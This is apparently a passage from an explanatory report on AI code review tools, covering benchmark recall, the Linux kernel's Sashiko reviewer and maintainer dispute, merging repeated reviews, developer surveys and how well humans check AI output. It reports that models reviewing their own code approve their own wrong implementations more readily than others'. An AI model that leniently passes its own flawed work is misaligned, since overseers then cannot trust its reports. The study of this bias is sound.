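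Agents had lower recall on large diffs, on diffs that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests that fixed other bugs. Recall was much higher when the bug was visible in the diff itself. In some of the failures the researchers read, the agent had relied on a misleading pull-request description or code comment.

On 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' bug fixes in training, but they could not have seen the private ones. Results on well-known open-source projects may therefore overstate how well models perform on a company's own code.

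### Wrong code that passes its tests

Newer models still let many subtle errors through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but stronger tests, followed by a check of the labels, showed that 55 were wrong. The models could run code and write their own tests, and had to accept or reject each patch.

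| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The "effort" setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. False alarms were rare. Across all settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, about 9%.

The acceptance rates may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. Without those patches, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically clear for any model. The patches were also unusually hard cases, since ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures, but a team that already runs tests needs a reviewer to catch the errors those tests miss.

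### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they normally add a line that starts with "Fixes:" and names the commit that introduced the bug. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, used these lines to find known bugs for testing Sashiko, a review system that he and his colleagues built with support from Google, his employer. Sashiko reads the patches that developers send to the kernel's mailing lists for review.

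According to the README for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, each review has eleven stages. The first seven look for different kinds of problem, such as errors in memory use or security, and one of these seven checks whether the code does what the commit message describes. The last four merge duplicates, weigh each concern against the evidence for dismissing it, filter out false positives and write the report.

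Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs with a "Fixes:" line. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53% of them, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. He did not filter the bugs, and some, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see in the code, so no reviewer could be expected to find them all.

He also points out that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and the README concludes that Sashiko is in some sense already above the human level. The test can't show this, because bugs that reviewers catch before the merge never get a "Fixes:" line, so the sample contains only bugs that reviewers missed. If Sashiko had reviewed every patch first and developers had corrected everything it found, the later fixes would cover only bugs that Sashiko had missed, and it would score 0%. The 53% does show that Sashiko could catch many bugs that reviewers now miss.

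The evidence on false positives is weaker. Gushchin gave no figure in the announcement and asked for a set of commits known to be correct, on which any reported bug would be a false alarm. The README later gave the rate as "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manual checks, and described most of the false positives as a grey area.

### Whether developers should have to answer Sashiko

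The false-positive rate became important when a maintainer wanted to make Sashiko's comments binding. In March 2026, Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, posted nine patches to simplify a function in the kernel's memory management, an area he helps maintain. Andrew Morton, who merges changes to that area, replied that Sashiko had raised questions about the patches. He soon said he would not apply patches until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted all its questions. The dispute that followed may matter to many other parts of the kernel, according to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article on the Linux news site LWN.

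Morton argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that Sashiko finds them. He thought its comments would be worth checking even if only half of them were right. He would accept the project merging less code, with fewer bugs, as a result.

Stoakes estimated from experience that about half of the comments were valid, and said the others could be wildly wrong or irrelevant. Some were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they were valid, which added to the work of already overloaded maintainers. He feared that newcomers would keep rewriting their patches to satisfy false comments. Because a second run often produces new comments, he also asked whether a set of patches would ever be finished.

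Another developer, Pedro Falcato, objected that the project would require an AI review even though it did not require one from its own expert maintainers. Morton replied that very little unreviewed code got in. But Mike Rapoport found that between 24% and 40% of the area's commits in releases 6.10 to 6.15 had no recorded review.

Morton also counted authors' replies to Sashiko's reviews. Authors agreed in 22 cases that the patches needed changes and disagreed in two, while 10 to 15 reviews had no reply yet. Morton called this a very high hit rate. Stoakes pointed out in his reply of 24 March 2026 that a review counts as a hit if just one of its comments is right.

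Both could be correct. If half of all comments are valid and a review contains four, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, assuming the comments are independent. This is close to Morton's 22 out of 24, or 92%. Authors would agree that nearly every review contained a valid comment, but half the comments they read would still be invalid.

Stoakes was already using the tool in his own reviews, but he wanted maintainers to decide which comments mattered and to concentrate on the most serious. Gushchin also thought it unreasonable to demand an answer to every comment, but reasonable to expect one for critical and severe problems. He argued that a system that found every bug would be attractive even if 20% of its reports were false.

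In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment under the LWN article, iabervon (2026) argued that Sashiko could make the kernel worse if its convincing false alarms led developers to introduce more bugs than it caught. Another reader replied that this seemed overblown, because in his own use Sashiko had never wrongly insisted on a fix. The 53% detection rate doesn't count bugs that developers add in response to a review, so it can't show which of them is right.

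### Measuring agreement between runs

According to Sashiko's README, the tool may find different bugs when it reviews the same patch again. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn this off in the settings, but the answers may still vary. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output identical. None of the tasks was code review, but accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. One possible reason is that providers process requests from several users together to save computing power.

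Atil and colleagues measure the total agreement rate, the share of questions to which every run gives the same answer. This measure suits a verdict such as "accept" or "reject". *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) instead sorts each of three responses into one of four categories and calculates the entropy of the results, which is zero if all three fall into the same category and rises as they spread across more categories.

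A normal review is a list of findings, so two reviews can agree in part. A simple measure is the number of findings that all runs share, divided by the number of different findings in any run. Suppose a tool reviews the `get_setting` change three times, and the change has four real problems:

| Finding | Real problem? | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The docstring wrongly promises `None` | Yes | Found | Found | Found |
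| Another function still expects `None` | Yes | Found | | Found |
| No test covers a missing name | Yes | | Found | |
| The description wrongly says "behaviour unchanged" | Yes | | | |
| The program never imports `store` | No | Found | | |
| `name` could be a number | No | | Found | |
| The connection to the store stays open | No | | | Found |

The three runs produced six different findings, of which one appeared in all three, so the agreement is 1/6, or 17%. This measure tends to fall as the number of runs increases, because a single miss excludes a finding. Averaging the agreement between each pair of runs avoids this. Runs 1 and 3 share two of four findings, and each of the other pairs shares one of five, so the average is 30%.

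Zeng and colleagues had one model review the SWR-Bench pull requests five times. Only 27 correct findings appeared in all five runs. For comparison, a single run of Gemini 2.5 Flash found about 130 of the 950 listed problems, and it had the lowest recall of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested with PR-Review. The researchers suggest that some of the variation comes from optional comments on matters of taste. Newer models may be more consistent.

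### Merging several reviews

Variation has one advantage, because a second review may find what the first one missed. If each run has a chance p of finding a particular problem, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is:

```
chance of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a problem that a single run finds 30% of the time, three runs would find it 66% of the time. But false alarms also accumulate, and they may do so faster than real findings if each run makes different mistakes. The three reviews of `get_setting` show the trade-off:

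| What the developer sees | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any single run | 67% | 50% |
| All findings from the three runs | 50% | 75% |
| Only findings that appear in at least two runs | 100% | 50% |

Keeping only findings that repeat across runs removes one-off mistakes, but it also discards real problems that only one run reported, such as the missing test here. It doesn't remove a false alarm that the model raises every time.

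Zeng and colleagues tried another method, in which a model reads all the reviews, drops findings it classifies as wrong and writes a combined report. With ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision, calculated from the reported scores, stayed at about 17%, so the merging step kept the proportion of false findings from growing. The number of false findings on the 1,000 pull requests still roughly doubled, from about 650 in a single run to about 1,400 in the merged reviews.

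The gain in recall was also much smaller than the formula predicts. If every problem had a 13.9% chance of discovery in each run, ten runs would find 78% of them. The ten runs actually found 30%, probably because the model finds some problems often and others almost never, and repetition does little for the second group. The merging step may also have removed some real findings.

Most of the benefit of merging reviews came from the first five. Five merged runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly outperformed a single run of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a score that combines precision and recall, and cost about a third less.

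With newer models, improving the prompt may raise recall more cheaply than using several agents. In CRBugBench, a prompt that encouraged the agent to explore further improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by a tenth. Using several agents, for example to pool independent reviews, improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

### Models that review their own code

Repeated runs can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The same problem arises when one model writes the code and then reviews it. A model that wrongly assumes a missing setting returns `None` may write a function that relies on this, approve the function in review, and write a test based on the same assumption. If the test replaced the real store with a simulated one that returned `None`, it would pass.

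*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tests how models judge their own mistakes. Ten models each reviewed code written by all ten, including their own. Each model's code comprised 109 pairs of a wrong and a correct implementation, which made 21,800 reviews. Among the seven more lenient reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 showed the clearest bias toward its own code, accepting 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of those by other models. GLM-5.3 accepted 98% of its own and 94% of the others', and Claude Opus 5 accepted 94% and 88%. The other four lenient reviewers showed no clear difference.

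Running tests did not solve the problem. The reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and limiting the analysis to these reviews changed each rate by at most two percentage points. This fits the idea that a reviewer who misunderstands the request will also test for the wrong behaviour.

The results support using a different model as the reviewer, at least for code by Opus 5.5, but the benefit may be small. Opus 5.5 still accepted three-quarters of the other models' wrong implementations. One reason may be that models miss the same kinds of defects because they learn from similar code. Opus 5.5's greater leniency towards its own code may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are subtler, which would make them harder for any reviewer to detect.

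A reviewer with a fresh context starts a new conversation without the author's plan and reasoning. This should make it less likely to accept the author's explanation, but a model of the same kind would still have the same habits from training. The Claude reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even though they never saw the messages of the agents that wrote them. A fresh context is therefore not enough to catch most subtle errors. To find out how much it helps, researchers would have to compare these reviewers with others that had read the author's conversation.

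## Why developers use these tools but hesitate to rely on them

Many developers find AI reviews useful but still check them. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for code review, and four-fifths of those who had used it did so at least half the time. When asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet 89% of those asked about AI comments on pull requests said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

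### Faster reviews, but no relief from the workload

AI had made reviewing faster for 68% of respondents and slower for 11%. But 62% still found it hard to keep up with the code they had to or wanted to review, and 56% said this had become harder since code authors began to use AI. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

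AI review probably did not cause that difficulty. One interviewee built a review agent because pull requests had begun to arrive so fast that he could have spent his whole day on them. A single survey also can't show whether AI review saves time, because the same people might have been even further behind without it.

The survey has other limits. It covers only one company. The paper does not name it, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Only about 9% of the invited developers responded, and different groups answered different questions. Most of the interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. All the answers are opinions, and nobody measured whether the reviews had improved.

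Records of actual work also suggest that review has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data on 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. According to the August 2026 version, coding agents made programmers more productive, but software output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is evidence about agents that write code, so it doesn't show how much time review tools save.

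A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, supports the same conclusion. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since their organisations adopted AI, 38% had seen reviews slow down and 25% had seen them speed up. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI review tool and stands to gain if companies worry about review capacity.

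Developers seem to have fewer doubts about generated documentation. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 74% of developers who used AI to write documentation called it very or extremely effective, the highest rating for any of 11 tasks. The figure for code review was 47%. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, also reports that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing. Developers could rate inaccurate documentation highly, because they may never learn that a docstring is false.

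### What developers complain about

Newman and colleagues asked how often developers met particular problems with AI review:

| Problem | Met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| The AI comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| The reviewer relied on AI, then worried about not having read the change closely enough | 46% |
| The author did not engage with the AI comments | 45% |
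| A comment was not worth making | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| A comment was inaccurate or incomplete | 35% |
| A comment was wrong because the tool lacked unwritten project knowledge | 32% |
| A comment was wrong because the tool overlooked code or documentation outside the pull request | 28% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These figures are shares of developers, so the 54% is not the proportion of important issues that the tools miss. Respondents could also report only misses that someone had noticed. But the answer helps explain why developers still review changes themselves. If a tool posts no comment on a file, the reviewer can't tell whether the file is sound or the tool missed a defect.

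Long comments take time to read even when they are right, and many minor ones can hide the few that matter. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One developer wanted only the file, the line number and a short, specific remark. Another said of automatic checks in general that "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them", and that people then miss the real issues. A tool's bad reputation can also persist after the tool improves. An interviewee in the larger study expected colleagues to ignore their review bot because its first versions had been so noisy.

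The WirelessCar researchers also examined how a tool's suggestions affect the reviewer's own reading. Ten developers each reviewed two pull requests with an assistant built on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant could search the change, the rest of the code and the task description. For one pull request, it gave a summary and a list of possible problems before the developer began. For the other, it only answered questions.

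In a trial by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues, most participants preferred to get the assistant's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask it questions instead when they knew the code well. One participant felt influenced by the suggestions and worried about focusing on them and missing something else. Getting the assistant's review first may therefore be more likely to make developers' own reviews shallow, even though most preferred it. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because it covered the developers' experience and not the number of defects they found.

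Newman and colleagues report no strategies that developers use to avoid overreliance. They list several for every other major problem except the effort of using the tools. Some of their interviewees avoided using AI agents for review because they feared losing their understanding of the code.

The 35% figure for inaccuracy probably overstates outright errors, because the question also covered incomplete comments. Developers also reject many comments that are true but unwanted, as the studies of rejected comments showed. Comments that are wrong but plausible are more dangerous. One interviewee had seen authors introduce problems by changing their code to follow comments that only seemed to make sense.

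Missing knowledge causes some of these errors. Searching the repository could reveal that `store.read` raises an error, but would reveal that the team intends this only if someone has written it down. Interviewees ran into these problems more often in old codebases, where outdated and current practices coexist and a model may copy the wrong one.

### What it costs to check a comment

Suppose a review tool leaves ten comments on a pull request, and the author needs two minutes to check each one. If three are right, the author spends 20 minutes to find three useful comments. The tool saves time only if each of them is worth about seven minutes or more:

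```
value needed per right comment = minutes per check / share of comments that are right
                               = 2 / 0.3
                               ≈ 7 minutes
```

A better variable name may not be worth seven minutes. The result also depends heavily on how long each check takes and on whether the author judges the comments correctly:

| Ten comments | Total cost | Value needed per right comment |
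|---|---|---|
| Two minutes per check, six right | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Two minutes per check, three right | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Ten minutes per check, three right | 100 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Two minutes per check, three right, and the author follows a wrong one that costs an hour to undo | 80 minutes | 27 minutes |

Both checking times are realistic, since the JabRef maintainer needed 20 seconds for a README recommendation and checks in the DocPrism study took 5 to 15 minutes per function.

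The calculation changes if the tool sometimes prevents a serious bug. Suppose a bug that reaches users takes a working day, or 480 minutes, to find and repair. At two minutes per check, reading 240 comments takes the same time, so the team breaks even if just one of them prevents such a bug. A team that handles payments might therefore accept a tool that is usually wrong, while a team building a throwaway prototype might turn off a much more accurate one. The same reasoning supports Andrew Morton's position in the dispute over Sashiko.

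But if a test or a colleague would have caught the same bug an hour later, a correct comment saves much less than a day. Developers also don't know in advance which of the 240 comments is about the serious bug, so they can't skip any. A tool can reduce this problem by ranking its findings by severity, if the ranking is good.

The way an AI review is run also affects who has to check it. One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study did not run AI reviews on coworkers' pull requests, because the interviewee would then be responsible for verifying everything the AI said. If a bot posts the comments automatically, the pull request's author has to verify them instead.

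Documentation is usually easiest to check for the developer who has just written or changed the code. Someone who has just changed `get_setting` could check its docstring in under a minute. A programmer who reads it a year later would have to open the store's file, which the docstring was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who answers for a change that a model wrote

Reviewers are also wary of AI-written changes themselves, whether or not they use AI to review them. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

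| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would most often approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would most often approve after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

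For AI-written changes, respondents rely less on tests and more on their own reasoning, which takes longer. This caution is understandable, since a model's tests can contain the same mistakes as its code. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong.

Reviewers may not act the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex. The 239 survey respondents were also volunteers, and the researchers had contacted many of them because they reviewed code in well-known open-source projects.

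Responsibility matters because a reviewer who doesn't understand a change normally asks its author. For human-written changes, 77.9% of respondents base their trust partly on the author's track record. For AI-written changes, 57.5% consider the expertise of the person who prompted the model, and only 32.3% consider the tool's reputation. Many respondents therefore still look for a person who understands the change, even if a model wrote it.

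Organisations haven't settled who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. When the LeadDev survey asked about this scenario, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it, according to Kerner. The scenario is realistic, since 47% said their organisation relies on coding agents to review their own code, even though a model may overlook its own mistakes.

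AI review can also make it unclear whether a person has looked at a change. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that authors see an automated review and conclude that no human has reviewed the code. Some reviewers therefore add a note saying they have read the change themselves.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used answers from the same 239 people to examine who does the extra work. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. A contributor can now produce a change in minutes and leave the reviewer to work out whether it fits the project, what could go wrong and who will maintain it. The researchers call this work "reviewability debt".

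Few respondents would turn down a change only because an AI wrote it. Respondents were more willing to review such a change if it was limited in scope and came with an explanation of its purpose and evidence beyond passing automated tests. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and someone who would maintain the code after the merge.

Stricter rules can shift some of the burden to newcomers. The paper cites a study of 294 open-source repositories in which researchers estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of these contributors may have understood their changes well but had no track record to show it.

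### Are people good at checking?

Developers usually guard against these tools' errors by having a person check the output. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks protect a project only if the people doing them can tell correct output from incorrect output.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a docstring and an assertion about the function's result, and judged whether each assertion was correct. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the assertions, and half of them were wrong.

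Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both, and no lower when they were mistaken. Experience with programming, Python or language models did not predict who would do well.

One function returns the values that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it should return `[1]`, but the wrong assertion kept the duplicate and expected `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

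With these success rates, checking would leave many errors in place. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 20 are wrong. Programmers who performed like the participants would accept about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, down from 20% before checking, and the programmers would reject about 21 correct ones.

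Most of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation, which was sometimes wrong or incomplete. The explanations did not clearly improve participants' accuracy, even when they were exact. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no explanation. The researchers treat this difference as anecdotal. But the incomplete explanations clearly raised participants' average confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

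These percentages are for assertions, so they don't apply directly to docstrings, READMEs or review comments. Errors in documentation could be easier or harder to spot, because prose is easier to read than an assertion's compact logic but often less exact. The participants had no personal knowledge of the code, while an author checking a generated docstring knows what the function should do. Most developers also would not expect half of what they check to be wrong.

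In a smaller follow-up, ten other programmers judged five assertions each and explained their thinking aloud. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when an assertion is hard, so intuition may not have caused the errors. Still, trying a concrete example is often a quick way to check. Anyone who doubts the docstring of `get_setting` can look up a name that doesn't exist and see whether the result is `None` or an error.

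Human checking can still be a useful filter, as the Ubisoft trial suggested. But a comment that passes may be wrong, and Kaufman and Murali's experiment suggests that the checker's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

### Should human review be compulsory?

Newman and colleagues describe a dispute over whether every change still needs a human reviewer. Guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and from Debian, a free operating system, require human review of all pull requests on grounds of security and human responsibility. At the other extreme, OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have each built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

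Many open-source projects allow AI-assisted contributions but set conditions on them. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Human involvement is a looser requirement than human review, since contributors may only have to understand and check the work themselves.

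Supporters of compulsory review can point out that even the best agent in CRBugBench missed some bugs that human reviewers had caught. Review also serves purposes other than finding bugs. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees did not want to automate review fully because it was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. A named reviewer also gives the project someone who can explain why it accepted a change.

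The main argument against compulsory review is that it cannot make reviewers read the code carefully. Another interviewee said many people approve pull requests as a formality. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before a merge. But 58% said they understand the purpose of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If reviewers approve changes they haven't understood, compulsory review slows the work and gives a false sense of safety. The best agent in CRBugBench also caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

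Some organisations may give up human review without deciding to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized company that committed in 2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues, who cite the case, the review load rose with the number of changes, and AI review largely replaced human review.

One compromise is to use a change's risk to decide whether a human reviews it. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to accept human review until their record improves. The chief executive recommends sending changes to payments, access rights or database structure to an engineer who owns that area.

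This directs human attention to the changes where a missed defect would do the most harm. But someone has to recognise those changes first, and in the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Even a one-line change like the one to `get_setting` can break other programs.

Better records would help settle the dispute over human review. A company could compare how many defects reach users under different review rules, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track such defects. Most of the others would have trouble telling whether dropping human review had done any harm.

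### What developers say helps

Newman and colleagues asked which practices had helped most. For AI review, they asked respondents to choose the two most helpful practices among those they had used or seen, then estimated the chance that each practice would rank first:

| Practice for AI review | Used or seen | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Authors run an AI review before they ask for a human one | 69% | 29% |
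| The tool makes several passes, or several agents review the change | 55% | 20% |
| The team gives the tool written instructions for the project | 55% | 11% |
| The tool gets access to more code and supporting information | 46% | 11% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 48% | 8% |

In the most popular practice, the author sorts through the tool's comments. The author usually knows the change best and can dismiss a false comment faster than a reviewer could. Reviewers then see fewer obvious mistakes. A participant in the WirelessCar trial also thought the assistant would be more useful before a review than during one. But an author who did not read the generated code may let the same model write it, review it and answer the comments.

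Some independent evidence supports the second practice. In the SWR-Bench tests, merging several reviews found more real problems, but also more false ones. Some interviewees noticed that extra agents sometimes reported the same issues again.

Written instructions and better documentation help with agents' lack of project knowledge. But one interviewee had seen agents treat documented decisions as stricter than the team intended, which created extra friction. Out-of-date instructions can also mislead agents, as the experiments with instruction files showed, so a team that documents its unwritten rules also has to keep that text accurate.

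The researchers also asked about practices that need not involve AI:

| Other practice | Used or seen | Among respondents' two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards code review | 27% | 16% |
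| A pull request must be ready before the author requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The project blocks pull requests that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Developers get training or sessions to share knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages promote a better review culture | 22% | 3% |

Common practices have an advantage in this ranking, because respondents chose their top two from those they knew. Only 12% had used or seen training, but 10% chose it, which is most of the people who knew it. Meetings about review culture were more common, but few people favoured them. This comparison is still rough, because someone who knew only two practices had little choice.

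Newman and colleagues acknowledge that none of these ratings is a measured effect. Developers may favour self-review because it makes someone else do more of the work, and a practice that feels helpful may not reduce defects. A better test would randomly assign some teams to run an AI review before each human one, then compare their total working time and the defects that reach users with those of other teams. The total would have to include code authors' time, or the practice could look efficient just because it moves work from reviewers to authors.
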